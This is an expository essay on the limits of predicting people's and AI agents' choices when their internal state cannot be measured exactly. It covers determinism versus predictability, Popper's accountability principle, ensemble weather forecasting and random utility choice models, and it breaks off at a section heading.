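# Limits on predicting the choices of people and AI agents whose internal state cannot be known exactly

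## What it means to predict a decision

To predict a decision is to state what someone will choose before they choose it. Pollsters, insurers and generals do this in their work, and psychologists and economists have tried to make a science of it. According to an old argument, any such science has a limit. On this view, we can identify which actions are plausible for a given person in a given situation, but when she finds two options nearly equal, we cannot predict which one she will take, because the deciding difference is too small for anyone to measure. The argument is about measurement and does not depend on souls, free will or quantum physics, so we can check it one piece at a time.

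A decision can be partly predictable. Suppose Ruth, an accountant, has five job offers and must answer by Friday. Her friends know her well and would bet heavily against three of them, because one is too far away, one pays badly and one would bore her. They expect her to choose one of the other two, a hospital that pays slightly more or a publisher that is closer to her home, but they can't predict which. On Friday she joins the publisher.

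Ruth's *internal state* is everything inside her at a given moment that helps to determine what she does next. It includes her opinion of each job, her memories, her mood, how rested she is, and a great deal of brain activity that nobody has a name for. Her *margin* is how much more she values her best option than her second-best at the moment of choice. Suppose she values the publisher at 71 on a scale of 100, the hospital at 70 and the next offer at 50, so her margin is 1. If her friends can judge each value to within 3 points, their estimate of the gap between any two offers can be wrong by as much as 6 points, which is more than her margin. A choice is a *near tie* when its margin is smaller than the error with which an observer can measure it. Whether a choice is a near tie therefore depends on the observer as well as the chooser. Ruth's choice would not be a near tie for somebody who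 could judge each value to within a third of a point.

A *point prediction* names the single action that the person will take ("Ruth will join the publisher"). A *range prediction* names a set of possible actions, with or without probabilities, and excludes the rest ("the publisher or the hospital, and none of the others"). A range prediction can still be wrong, as her friends' would have been if Ruth had taken the third job. A friend could also toss a coin to choose between the two and announce a point prediction, which would come true about half the time, but he would have no grounds for it. The philosopher of science Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, refused to count guessing as predictive inference because the guesser cannot know when his guess is right and so can place no confidence in it.

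### Laplace's intelligence

The standard picture of perfect prediction comes from the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace. His *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902, in English translation), which grew out of a 1795 lecture, describes an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the situation of everything that exists. If it could also analyse these data, a single formula would describe the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom, and the intelligence would see the future as clearly as the past.

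Laplace took astronomy as his model. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets seen in 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same one, and he predicted that it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the start of April 1759. Laplace counted this forecast as verified. He thought that the path of a molecule of air is as strictly determined as a planet's orbit, and that the two seem different only because of our ignorance.

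Laplace applied the same principle to choices, including those that seem to have no reason. If a person acted in one situation but not in another exactly like it, he argued, the choice would be an effect without a cause. He thought that people who believe they chose between indifferent things for no reason have overlooked the reason. On this view, something, however slight, tipped Ruth towards the publisher.

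Laplace did not think people could always find such things out. He wrote that the human mind will remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described, which is why the passage comes near the front of a book about probability. For him, probability depends partly on our ignorance and partly on our knowledge. He gives the example of three urns, A, B and C, one holding only black balls and the other two only white. Somebody is about to draw a ball from C. An onlooker who knows nothing more gives black a probability of one third. One who knows that A holds white balls gives it one half, and one who knows that A and B both hold white balls is certain of black, although the contents of C are the same for all three. If Ruth's friends put her chances of joining the publisher at fifty-fifty, that figure may likewise reflect how much they know more than it reflects Ruth herself.

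### Determinism and predictability

Laplace's passage runs two claims together. One is determinism, the claim that the present state of the world fixes its future. The other is predictability, the claim that somebody can work that future out. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write determinism as an equation:

U<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>L</sub>(U<sub>0</sub>)

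Here U<sub>0</sub> is the state of the universe at some starting time, U<sub>t</sub> is its state at a later time, and f<sub>L</sub> is a law-like function that maps each starting state to exactly one later state. Determinism is true if such a function exists, whether or not anybody can discover U<sub>0</sub>, write down f<sub>L</sub> and finish the calculation before time t. Rummens and Cuypers therefore separate external predictability, which would belong to an observer outside the universe with perfect knowledge of it, from embedded predictability, which would belong to a person or computer inside it. Ruth's friends are embedded, as are all other human and AI forecasters. Rummens and Cuypers accept that determinism implies external predictability but deny that it implies embedded predictability.

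Capable people have long confused determinism with predictability. *The Transcendental Character of Determinism* (Patrick Suppes, 1993) quotes the philosopher A. J. Ayer reasoning that if determinism is valid, then anyone who knew enough about the past could predict the future. In a Royal Society lecture printed in 1986, the mathematician James Lighthill apologised on behalf of his colleagues for misleading the educated public about how predictable Newtonian systems are. The website The Information Philosopher reproduces the passage.

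Some philosophers have argued that human behaviour is not deterministic because nobody can predict it. Richard Boyd (1972), in *Determinism, Laws, and Predictability in Principle*, rejected two assumptions behind such arguments: that deterministic laws must govern any deterministic system, and that such laws make events predictable "in principle". Izolda Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, draws on Boyd's paper to set out the full chain of reasoning. If a class of systems behaves deterministically, then a set of deterministic laws governs that class. If so, any event in such a system has earlier conditions that suffice to produce it, and somebody who knew those conditions and the laws could deduce the event in advance. Takács calls this chain scientific determinism and treats it as equivalent to predictability, whereas Boyd argues that a system can behave deterministically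 without its events being predictable in principle.

Chris Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, reports Boyd's suggestion that f<sub>L</sub> may not be effectively computable, which means that no step-by-step procedure delivers its values. The future would then be as fixed as Laplace believed, but no one could calculate it. Dorst replies that f<sub>L</sub> is computable in plenty of possible universes, and that even where it is not, a computable approximation may work for limited stretches of time. That seems right as a warning against making too much of the suggestion. But Boyd's conclusion still stands, as Dorst recognises, because one possible case is enough to show that determinism does not entail predictability.

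According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, parts of the world could also be highly predictable without the world being deterministic, and for finite agents predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". The friends' failure to predict Ruth's choice is therefore no evidence that it lacked a cause, and a correct prediction would not have proved that it had one.

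### The argument in four steps

With determinism out of the way, the argument about near ties is short:

1. A person chooses the option that she values most at the moment of choice.
2. An observer measures those values with some error.
3. Some choices have margins smaller than any error the observer can achieve.
4. For those choices, therefore, the observer can predict only a range.

Suppose Ruth's friends estimate the value she places on the hospital's offer at 72, the publisher's at 69 and the next at 51, each within 3 points of the truth. The offer she values most cannot have an estimate more than 6 points below the highest, so her friends can rule out every offer estimated below 66. That leaves the hospital and the publisher, and the estimates are not precise enough to tell which she values more. A friend who predicted a single offer by picking the highest estimate would name the hospital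 and be wrong.

If "values most" means no more than "chooses", step 1 is true by definition and the observer in step 2 has nothing to measure. Step 1 therefore requires values that exist apart from the choice and that other evidence could reveal. It also requires the choice to follow those values, which experiments on human choice test by giving the same person the same options more than once. Anjali Sifar and Nisheeth Srivastava (2022), in *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, measured how consistently individuals choose between risky options. They concluded that human preferences are "irreducibly noisy" and that the precision of recent choice models is therefore illusory. If they are right, some of the prediction error comes from the chooser, and better instruments will not remove it.

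Hardly anyone would deny step 2 as stated. The open question is how much error a forecaster can tolerate. That question comes next, along with Karl Popper's demand for *accountability*, which requires that a theory let us calculate beforehand how precise our data must be for a prediction of given precision. The size of the error also matters when an observer must infer an agent's values from its past behaviour in other settings, and when the agent is a program whose state engineers can copy.

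The argument depends mostly on step 3, the claim that near ties exist, whether or not they are common. A sceptic may reasonably ask whether "achievable" means achievable with today's questionnaires, with some future brain scanner, or with any physical instrument at all. Whether step 3 holds depends on why near-equal options defeat measurement and how often people face them.

Scriven reached a conclusion similar to the one in step 4 by a different argument, and he did not see it as a defeat for the science of behaviour. He held that statements about the range of a person's alternatives matter more to psychology than exact laws do, partly because true and informative statements of this kind are easier to find. Whether he was too optimistic depends on how informative range predictions can be and how well forecasters of AI agents do in practice.

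### Three ways for a forecast to fail

The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that Ruth's values stay the same while her friends measure and discuss them. If they change, the forecast fails for a reason unrelated to near ties. People say "nobody could have predicted that" about at least three different obstacles, each with its own remedy.

**Missing data about the state.** Suppes gives the example of a simple deterministic rule: take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. In binary notation, each step moves the digits one place to the left and removes the leading one. An observer who knows only the first ten binary digits of the starting number therefore knows none of the remaining digits after ten steps. To predict further, he would need more digits, not a bigcomputer. Missing data can also prevent prediction when two options are nearly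 tied, even if the error does not grow, because it only has to exceed the margin between them at the moment of choice. Growth can still contribute, since a difference in Ruth's state on Monday that is far too small to notice may grow as large as that margin by Friday.

**Missing computing power.** A forecaster may know the state exactly and still be unable to work out what follows from it. Suppes's example is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine and every starting tape, whether the machine will eventually halt, although forecasters may still settle particular cases. Measurement error plays no part, because the symbols are discrete and can be read exactly. A milder obstacle, probably more relevant to decisions, is what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility,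 meaning that there is no essentially shorter way to find out what a system will do than to run or simulate it. A friend with a flawless scan of Ruth's brain might face this obstacle, and would then need a machine that could go through her deliberation before she did.

**An agent that reacts to the forecast.** A friend tells Ruth that she will obviously take the hospital job, which annoys her enough that she takes the other one. Scriven calls an agent that wants to falsify predictions about itself *contrapredictive*. Even with unlimited precision and computing power, Rummens and Cuypers' forecaster cannot announce a correct forecast to an agent that always does the opposite of what it is told it will do. This holds even if the agent strongly favored one option before hearing the forecast. In the simplest cases, the forecaster can avoid the problem by not telling the agent the forecast.

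These distinctions matter in practice for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Their developers and supervisors must decide in advance what to let them do, often in settings where nobody has yet watched them act. They can copy and read a program's internal state far more completely than anyone can read Ruth's, but the program's actions in a new setting are still hard to forecast.

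## How precisely a predictor must know the decision-maker

A forecaster who wrongly predicts someone's behaviour can say he didn't know enough about that person. Ruth's friend, who predicted she would choose the hospital, may say he would have predicted the publisher if he had known her a little better. He may be right, but unless he can say how much better, nobody can check his excuse. He can repeat it after any later failure, however much he has learned about Ruth by then, so no failure will count against his method.

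The philosopher Karl Popper proposed the principle of accountability in the first chapter of *The Open Universe*, which he wrote in the 1950s and published in 1982. Under this principle, a forecaster may blame a failed prediction on imprecise data only if he could have calculated beforehand, from his theory, how precise the data had to be.

### Precise conditions and precise measurements

Suppose a train runs at a steady speed of about 60 kilometres an hour, and we want to predict where it will be in two hours, to within a kilometre. If we are wrong about the speed by half a kilometre an hour, our prediction will be off by one kilometre. So we can work out before measuring anything that we need to know the speed to within half a kilometre an hour.

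The weaker form of Popper's principle requires only that we can calculate how precise the *initial conditions*, the facts about the starting state from which we calculate a prediction, must be to give the precision we want in the prediction. The Dutch meteorologist Hendrik Tennekes (1994) quotes Popper's statement of this form in *Karl Popper and the Accountability of Scientific Models*. Popper derived it from what he called "scientific" determinism, the claim that we could predict every event as precisely as we liked if we had sufficiently precise initial conditions.

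The stronger form is about measurements. We have to calculate the train's speed from something we can observe, such as the time the train takes to travel between two posts a kilometre apart. That takes about a minute, and a timing error of half a second produces an error of half a kilometre an hour in the speed. We can therefore work out how accurate the stopwatch must be. *Predictability past, predictability present* (Smith, 2006) describes Popper's principle in terms of measurement, calling a model accountable if it correctly specifies how accurately we must measure to obtain a forecast of a given accuracy.

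A theory of choice can meet the weaker demand and still fail the stronger one. Ruth values the publisher at 71 and the hospital at 70. If people take what they value most, her friends can predict her choice as long as their estimate of each value is off by less than half a point. But they can't observe her values. They can ask her questions, recall her past choices or perhaps one day scan her brain, and the theory gives them no way to calculate how many questions or how fine a scan it would take to get within half a point.

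### Why rough success proves little

Popper applied the principle to the study of behaviour because many people find determinism plausible there. We can often say roughly what a familiar animal or person will do, and our predictions improve as we learn more. Popper argued that this is no evidence that we could predict behaviour as precisely as we liked if we knew enough.

Ruth values the third offer at 50, 21 points below the publisher. Her friends could rule that offer out even if each of their estimates were wrong by 10 points. They would need estimates about twenty times as precise to predict that she would pick the publisher over the hospital. Their success in ruling out the third offer is therefore no reason to think that they, or anyone, could make this harder prediction.

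Predicting people differs from measuring temperature, which a determinist may cite as something people once did badly and improved with better instruments. Physicists had theories connecting the height of a column of mercury to temperature, so they could work out how much error remained and where it came from. A friend who has known Ruth for ten years instead of five has no comparable way of telling how much error remains in his predictions. They may also stop improving, as they would if Sifar and Srivastava are right that people's preferences are themselves noisy.

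Popper also considered psychological arguments for determinism. People act for reasons, and we can usually find the reason afterwards. Ruth took the publisher's job offer because it was closer to home. If she had taken the hospital's, her friends would have said it was because the hospital paid more, and that explanation would have seemed just as good. Both reasons influence her, but neither lets anyone calculate which offer she will take.

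Psychological explanations name causes without making exact calculation possible. László Székely (2016) explains in *Indeterminizmus, kvantummechanika és akaratszabadság Karl Popper „nyitott világegyetem”-ében*, a Hungarian study of Popper on indeterminism and free will, that for Popper a free decision may have causes, so long as nobody could calculate the decision from them. Popper therefore regarded determinism in physics as a more serious challenge than determinism in psychology.

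Popper also appealed to intuition, finding it absurd that a physicist or physiologist could predict Mozart's G minor symphony in every detail by studying Mozart's body and surroundings. Székely cites the philosopher László E. Szabó's objection that Popper lets his existing beliefs about free will settle the dispute in advance. The objection is fair against the Mozart example, which will persuade only people who share the intuition. The argument from accountability doesn't depend on that intuition, because it only requires the determinist to say how detailed the study of Mozart would have to be.

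### Thresholds

Choices aren't necessarily easier to predict than symphonies just because they have fewer possible outcomes. A forecaster only has to name one of Ruth's five offers, but a small difference in her state of mind could change which one she accepts. Popper follows his section on behaviour with one on critical temperatures and the all-or-nothing principle, which both concern systems where a smooth change in one quantity produces an abrupt change in the result. Water that is cooled gradually stays liquid until it reaches its freezing point, and a nerve cell fires a full impulse if the stimulus is strong enough and otherwise none.

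Predicting a result with only two possible values can still require very precise data, because the precision needed depends on how close the situation is to the dividing line between them. If tonight's low will be 10 degrees above freezing, a forecaster accurate to within 3 degrees can safely rule out frost. If it will be a tenth of a degree above freezing, the forecaster must be accurate to within less than a tenth of a degree.

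Choices work in the same way if people take what they value most. The threshold is the point where the best two options are worth the same, and the distance from it is the margin. If each estimate may be wrong by up to *e* points and the margin is *m*, the better option is certain to have the higher estimate only when

2*e* < *m*

Popper requires the forecaster to calculate the necessary precision beforehand, but that precision depends on the margin, which the forecaster doesn't know until he has measured it. If his errors stay below 5 points, he can promise to predict every choice whose margin is at least 10 points. But no single level of precision is enough for every choice, because there is no smallest possible margin.

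He can still prevent himself from blaming a wrong prediction on imprecise data. Before he looks at Ruth's case, he can state his error as 3 points and commit to naming an offer only if its estimate is more than 6 points above all the others. He would then not predict whether Ruth will choose the hospital or the publisher. If he did name an offer and Ruth took another, he would have to admit that his errors were larger than he had claimed or that his theory of how she chooses was wrong.

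### Ensemble forecasts

Weather forecasters must judge every day how far to trust their data, and they soon find out whether they were right. The proceedings of the *Workshop on New Developments in Predictability*, held by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in November 1991, list several papers on ensemble prediction, along with *Karl Popper and the accountability of numerical forecasting* (Tennekes, 1991). In his 1994 paper, Tennekes judged that Popper's demand is "nearly impossible to meet" for systems in which small initial differences grow large, and he examined what would follow if scientists insisted on it anyway.

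Ensemble forecasts help weather forecasters judge whether their data are precise enough for a given prediction. Forecasters start with their best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which they know is slightly wrong. They make, say, fifty versions of it, each differing from the original by no more than the likely error, and run the same weather model from each. If all fifty runs put tonight's low between 3 and 5 degrees, the errors in the data make little difference, and the forecasters can announce a low of about 4. If the runs range from minus 4 to plus 8, the data are too imprecise for a single figure, and the forecasters should give a range with probabilities.

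The spread of the runs therefore shows in advance how far to trust each forecast. The title *Forecasting forecast skill* (Tennekes, Baede and Opsteegh, 1986) describes this aim well. The physicist Tim Palmer, looking back on 25 years of operational ensemble forecasting, recalls the notion that the winter atmosphere has a "limit of deterministic predictability" of about two weeks. That limit is a single figure for the whole season, whereas an ensemble gives a separate estimate of predictability for each forecast.

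Probabilities are useful to people who have to act on forecasts. Smith discusses a builder named Charlie, who must decide whether to pour concrete that won't set properly if it freezes. If postponing the job would cost him £1,000 and ruined concrete would cost him £10,000, he should postpone whenever the chance of frost is above one in ten. If the forecaster gives only a low of 4 degrees, Charlie can't tell whether the chance is that high.

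A forecaster can also use an ensemble to estimate the chance of an event that lasts several days. Another of Smith's characters, Charlotte, runs power stations and worries about long cold spells. Suppose a forecaster tells her that each of four days has a 10 per cent chance of being cold. The chance of a four-day cold spell is 10 per cent if the same runs are cold on all four days, but it may be close to zero if different runs are cold on different days. The daily percentages are the same in both cases, so Charlotte needs to see the runs.

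A single frost doesn't refute a forecast that gave frost a 10 per cent chance, but a long record of outcomes can show that a forecaster's probabilities are wrong. Smith imagines a trader who bets only when the forecast puts his chance of winning above 90 per cent. If he wins only half of many such bets, he has a strong case against whoever sold him the forecasts.

### When the model is wrong

Smith extended Popper's principle from single forecasts to ensembles. An accountable ensemble forecast has only one defect, which is its finite number of runs. The real weather should look like another run from the same ensemble, so that no statistical test could distinguish it from the others.

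He doubts that forecasters will ever achieve this, because their models, like their data, contain errors. A model's structure may be wrong, so that no choice of numbers would make it correct. Running such a model fifty times shows how errors in the data could affect the forecast if the model were right, but the real weather may do something that none of the runs predicts.

Forecasters can check whether bad data could explain a failed forecast by looking for what Smith calls shadowing, meaning that some path of the model stays consistent with the observations over a given period, allowing for observational error. If there is such a path, a better starting estimate might have produced a good forecast. Otherwise the model is at fault, because no starting estimate would have reproduced what happened. This test is close to what Popper wanted, although forecasters can run it only after the event.

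Ruth's friends could also build an ensemble by varying their estimates of her five values within their margins of error, applying their theory to each version and counting how often each offer wins. The count would be useful for predicting her choice if she chooses by comparing stable values, but it would mislead them if she lets her sister decide, however accurate their estimates are.

### What a failure counts against

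According to Székely, Popper held that a single prediction problem in our world that fails the accountability test would be enough to refute "scientific" determinism. He thought classical physics already contained such problems. Reviewing Popper's *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith explains that Popper relied on a result by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, in which a vanishingly small initial difference can lead to an indefinitely large one later.

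A predictor can sometimes calculate how accurately it must know the present, even when the outcome is sensitive to small differences. In Suppes's doubling rule, each step removes one binary digit from the front of a number, so anyone who wants the first three digits after ten steps needs the first thirteen digits at the start. Maynard Smith was therefore too quick to agree with Popper that nobody can answer the question "how accurately must I know the present?" The difficulty arises with questions that have no time limit. For example, no finite list of digits can settle whether the number will ever reach exactly zero, because that depends on whether its digits eventually become all zeros.

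Even where accountability fails, it is doubtful that determinism fails too. Székely points out that the basic laws and equations of classical physics are deterministic, and he questions whether mathematical difficulties in complicated cases are a good reason to call it indeterministic. Popper's definition makes classical physics indeterministic, which obscures what was new in quantum mechanics, where the uncertainty is part of the theory itself and doesn't come from difficult calculations.

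A better definition is hard to find, however. In his notes to *Popper on Determinism* (1995), the philosopher Peter Clark warns that definitions of determinism tend to be either trivial or far too strong. Suppose we call a universe deterministic whenever some mathematical function gives its state at each moment. Any universe with a single history then qualifies, even one governed by coin tosses, because a list of what happened at each moment is such a function. Popper's definition avoids triviality by requiring that somebody could make the predictions, but it seems to me too strong, because it makes determinism depend on the abilities of predictors.

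In *Versions of Determinism*, Joseph Agassi (2022) attacks a different part of Popper's case. Popper also argued that no predictor inside the world can predict all its own future predictions, so a world where every event is predictable from within is impossible. Agassi replies that, by Popper's own standard, a scientific theory must be consistent. If this version of determinism contradicts itself, it was never scientific, and Popper has shown only that one badly chosen version is impossible. Another version could list all the forces in Newton's physics and add that the list is complete, a claim that the discovery of a new force would refute. If every problem in that physics has exactly one solution, as Laplace supposed, this version is both deterministic and testable.

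This is a good reply to the argument about self-prediction, but it largely does not address Popper's argument from accountability. That argument draws on work by Hadamard and Henri Poincaré against the assumption that mathematics can in principle solve every problem it raises. Agassi sets this work aside and expressly grants Laplace the assumption.

Popper claimed less than his critics suppose, and that is his best answer to them. He distinguished "scientific" determinism from metaphysical determinism, the view that the future is as unalterable as the past, and he admitted that nobody can refute metaphysical determinism. According to Maynard Smith, he wanted to show only that it doesn't follow from science, even from Newton's physics. On that reading, he was right. A theory's failure to be accountable counts against the theory and against any argument that cites its success as proof that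 all choices are predictable, but not against determinism itself. Boyd reached the same conclusion about determinism by a different argument.

Popper went further and held that chances are real features of the world. In his view, the whole set-up of a coin toss has a *propensity* of one half to produce heads, whatever anyone knows about the throw. Maynard Smith at first found this idiotic but later came to hold a similar view. He preferred to call an event random when it is not at present efficient to look into its causes, and he suspected that Popper would replace "at present" with "ever". Clark considers it a difficult open question how far unstable but deterministic systems can imitate random ones. Ruth's friends can't at present measure a margin of one point, and we can't determine from accountability alone whether anyone ever will.

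## Why near-equal options defeat measurement

So far, each estimate by Ruth's friends has been within 3 points of the truth. Real measurements seldom come with such a limit. Large errors are rarer than small ones, but an error of any size is possible. With errors like these, a forecaster's chance of predicting a choice correctly falls smoothly towards one half as the margin between the options shrinks, with no cutoff between choices he is certain to predict and choices he can't predict at all.

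### The odds of naming the right option

Suppose an agent must choose between options A and B. Let u(A) and u(B) be the values she places on them, and let *d* = u(A) − u(B). She chooses A if *d* is positive and B if it is negative. Her margin is |*d*|, the size of *d* regardless of its sign.

An observer takes a reading of *d*. The reading equals *d* plus an error, and the errors follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) centred on zero with standard deviation *s*. About two thirds of his readings therefore fall within *s* of the truth. He predicts A if the reading is positive and B if it is negative, so he goes wrong only when the error points the opposite way from *d* and is larger. His chance of being right is

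P(right) = Φ(|*d*| / *s*)

where Φ, the Greek letter phi, stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

| Margin | Chance of a correct prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.1 *s* | 54% |
| 0.5 *s* | 69% |
| *s* | 84% |
| 2 *s* | 98% |
| 3 *s* | 99.9% |

The chance of a correct prediction depends only on the ratio of margin to error. Ruth's margin is 1 point. If her friends measure the gap between the publisher and the hospital with an *s* of 3 points, they have a 63% chance of predicting her choice correctly. To reach 98%, they would have to cut *s* to half a point.

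Near ties are hard to predict because the choice depends on the difference between the options' values, and most of what an observer knows about the agent cancels out when he subtracts one value from the other. *Quantal Choice Analysis*, by the economist Daniel McFadden (1976), gives the example of people choosing between a bicycle and a pony. Their tastes for animals and machines largely determine which they pick. If they must choose between two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim, those tastes count equally for both, and the choice depends on smaller influences that nobody has recorded. Similarly, Ruth's friends know that she wants secure work that uses her training, but both of her best offers provide it, so they can't use this knowledge to predict which she will accept.

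Errors can cancel too. A friend who thinks Ruth is more cheerful than she is may overrate both offers by 10 points and still get the gap between them right. If the errors in the two values have standard deviations σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub> and correlation *r*, then

*s*<sup>2</sup> = σ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> − 2*r*σ<sub>1</sub>σ<sub>2</sub>

If each value has an error of 3 points, *s* is 4.2 points when the errors are uncorrelated, but only 1.9 points when their correlation is 0.8.

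### From one choice to many

The damage that near ties do to a forecaster's record depends on how often he meets them. Suppose he predicts many choices, and *d* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −*M* and *M*, where *M* is much larger than *s*. Averaging his chance of error over that range gives

average error ≈ 0.4 *s* / *M*

If *s* is a tenth of *M*, he gets 4% of the choices wrong. Halving *s* reduces the error rate to 2%, and halving *s* again reduces it to 1%, but no finite precision reduces it to zero.

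Most of his mistakes fall on the few choices with small margins. In the same example, a tenth of the choices have margins below *s*, and these account for about four fifths of his mistakes. A fifth of the choices have margins below 2*s*, and these account for 98% of his mistakes. If he makes no prediction when his reading is less than 2*s* from zero, he skips about a fifth of the choices and gets about one in a thousand of the others wrong.

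An even spread of margins is only an assumption. The average error depends on how many margins are close to zero, and it roughly doubles if twice as many are. Some clustering near zero seems likely, because people don't deliberate over options they can dismiss at once, and employers who want the same accountant tend to match each other's salaries. A longer list of options also brings the best two closer together. If the values of *n* options fall at random between 0 and 100, the average gap between the best two is 100/(*n* + 1), which is 33 points for two options, 17 for five and 1 for ninety-nine.

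Small error rates add up over a sequence of choices. A forecaster who is right about 96% of single choices has only a 13% chance of predicting 50 independent choices without a mistake (0.96^50 ≈ 0.13). Halving *s* raises that chance to 36%. Raising it to 95% would require reducing the original *s* by a factor of nearly forty.

Real choices are rarely independent. If Ruth buys the same coffee every morning, anyone who gets the first morning right will probably get the other 49 right as well. But one mistake can also spoil later predictions. A friend who wrongly predicts that Ruth will take a job at the hospital may go on to predict which of her new colleagues she will have lunch with, even though she will never meet them.

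### Small differences that grow

The observer in this model measures *d* at the moment of choice. Forecasters usually have to measure earlier, and their errors may grow in the meantime. Suppose an initial error *e*<sub>0</sub> grows at a steady rate *k*, so that after time *t* it has become *e*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*kt*</sup>. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of size *a*, his forecast is good until

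*T* = (1/*k*) ln(*a* / *e*<sub>0</sub>)

The length of the forecast grows only with the logarithm of the starting precision, so measuring the starting state ten times as precisely lengthens the forecast by only 2.3/*k*. If errors double every day, the gain is 3.3 days. Likewise, in Suppes's doubling rule, one more decimal digit at the start adds 3.3 steps.

Predicting a choice requires measurement error smaller than roughly the gap between the options. Suppose Ruth's friends measure the gaps between her offers on Monday to within a tenth of a point, and the error doubles daily. By Thursday the error is about 1 point, and they can no longer tell whether she rates the publisher or the hospital higher. The error would take more than a week to reach the 21 points between the publisher and the third offer, so on Friday they can still rule that offer out.

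Whether people's internal states behave like this is an empirical question. *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, by the psychologist Paul Meehl (1978), borrows a distinction from the physical chemist Irving Langmuir. Under *convergent causality*, slight differences cancel out in the long run, as errors do when somebody averages many measurements of a table. Under *divergent causality*, slight differences grow. For example, whether an object in unstable balance leans slightly to the right or the left can determine whether an avalanche buries a village.

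Meehl believed that important cases of divergent causality are more common in the behavioural sciences than elsewhere, but he gave no figures. Divergent causality was one of twenty difficulties in studying the mind that he thought of in about ten minutes, and he said he was listing them, not trying to prove them. His belief is an experienced psychologist's judgement, which is some evidence but not enough to estimate *k*.

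His list does suggest how small differences might grow in a person. Chemists call a reaction autocatalytic when one of its products speeds it up, and Meehl thought that anxiety and depression often work this way. An anxious person may sleep badly and so become more anxious. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, at least for a while. Meehl added that people differ in how strongly such processes reinforce themselves, so a forecaster who had measured *k* in one person could not assume the same value for another.

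The starting difference may also be impossible to recover. Meehl imagines a seven-year-old boy who innocently tells an off-colour joke at dinner. His later development depends partly on his father's exact tone of voice and expression, which nobody recorded and which he may not remember even after 500 hours of psychoanalysis.

Convergence can help the forecaster. The effects of a bad night on Monday may be gone by Friday, and someone with firm habits may return to them after most disturbances. For such a person, an error about Monday's mood affects the forecast less over time, and the forecaster needs to know only the habits.

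### Putting the noise into the model

Psychologists and economists often include the uncertainty in their description of the chooser. In a *random utility model*, each option's value is the sum of a fixed part and a random part, called noise, and the agent chooses the option with the highest value. The model can then be used to calculate the probability that the agent will choose each option.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that someone who compares the same two weights or samples of handwriting several times will not always give the same answer. He inferred that a person's inner response to each sample fluctuates around its most common level, and that she prefers whichever sample produces the higher response at the time. Her chance of preferring A to B is then Φ(*d*/*s*), where *d* is A's most common level minus B's, and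 *s* measures how much the difference between the two responses fluctuates. This is the same equation as the forecaster's, but the noise is now in the chooser. Thurstone's law also uses the formula above for combining two errors, because a generous mood can raise a person's opinion of both samples at once.

Thurstone used the law to infer values from choices. If a person prefers A on 84% of occasions, the margin equals *s*, and if she prefers it on 54%, the margin is a tenth of *s*. We can therefore measure her margin from how inconsistently she chooses, but only if she repeats the choice many times. Telling 54% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 600 repetitions, and Ruth chooses between these jobs once. Even a forecaster who knew the 54% figure would get the next choice wrong 46% of the time.

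Duncan Luce, another psychologist, took a different route in 1959. As McFadden explains, Luce began with an axiom about the probabilities themselves, which is that adding further options doesn't change the relative odds between two existing ones. It follows that each option has a weight, and that its probability is its share of the total weight. If the weights grow exponentially with value, this gives the *logit* formula:

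P(A) = e<sup>V(A)/μ</sup> / (e<sup>V(A)/μ</sup> + e<sup>V(B)/μ</sup> + …)

Here V is the fixed part of an option's value and μ sets the amount of noise. McFadden connected this formula to random utility. If the noise is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, the logit formula holds exactly when that distribution is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

In *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, Train derives the probability of a single yes-or-no decision, using the example of a person deciding whether to buy a new product. Her net benefit is the sum of V, which the researcher can observe, and ε, which he can't. She buys if the sum is positive, so the probability that she buys is the probability that ε is greater than −V. If ε follows the logistic distribution, another bell-shaped curve, that probability is e<sup>V</sup>/(1 + e<sup>V</sup>).

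With μ at 3 points, the logit formula gives a range prediction with probabilities for Ruth's choice: 58% for the publisher, 42% for the hospital, and less than 0.2% for the other three offers combined.

The formula mispredicts choices when some options are nearly identical. Suppose people choose a pony over a bicycle half the time, and the shop adds a second bicycle that differs only in colour. Luce's axiom gives each of the three options a probability of one third, but the new colour gives no one who preferred the pony a reason to switch. A more sensible forecast leaves the pony at one half and gives each bicycle a quarter. The error arises because the formula treats the noise in each option as independent, but anything that makes a person like one bicycle more will probably make her like the other more too.

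### Whose noise it is

The noise may represent what the observer doesn't know. Train writes a choice as *y* = *h*(*x*, ε), where *x* is everything relevant that the researcher observes and ε is everything relevant that the researcher doesn't. Together they fully determine the choice, so it has a probability only because the researcher can't see ε. Thurstone instead treats the noise as real variation in a person, who judges the same pair differently on different days.

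We may not be able to tell which it is from records of how often people choose each option. McFadden points out that a model in which one person draws new values for each choice is formally equivalent to one in which a researcher picks people at random from a population, each with fixed values. The 58% might mean that every accountant in Ruth's position wavers, or that 58% of them firmly prefer the publisher and 42% firmly prefer the hospital. To find out, researchers have to offer the same person the same choice again, as experiments on human choice do.

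Better knowledge of a chooser's usual values removes only the prediction error that comes from the observer's measurements. Suppose Ruth's friends know exactly that she values the publisher 1 point more on average, but the difference fluctuates from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 points. They will predict her choice correctly 63% of the time. If they instead measure the average difference with an error of 3 points, they will be right only 53% of the time. To do better than 63%, they would need to know her internal state on Friday itself.

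### Buridan's Principle

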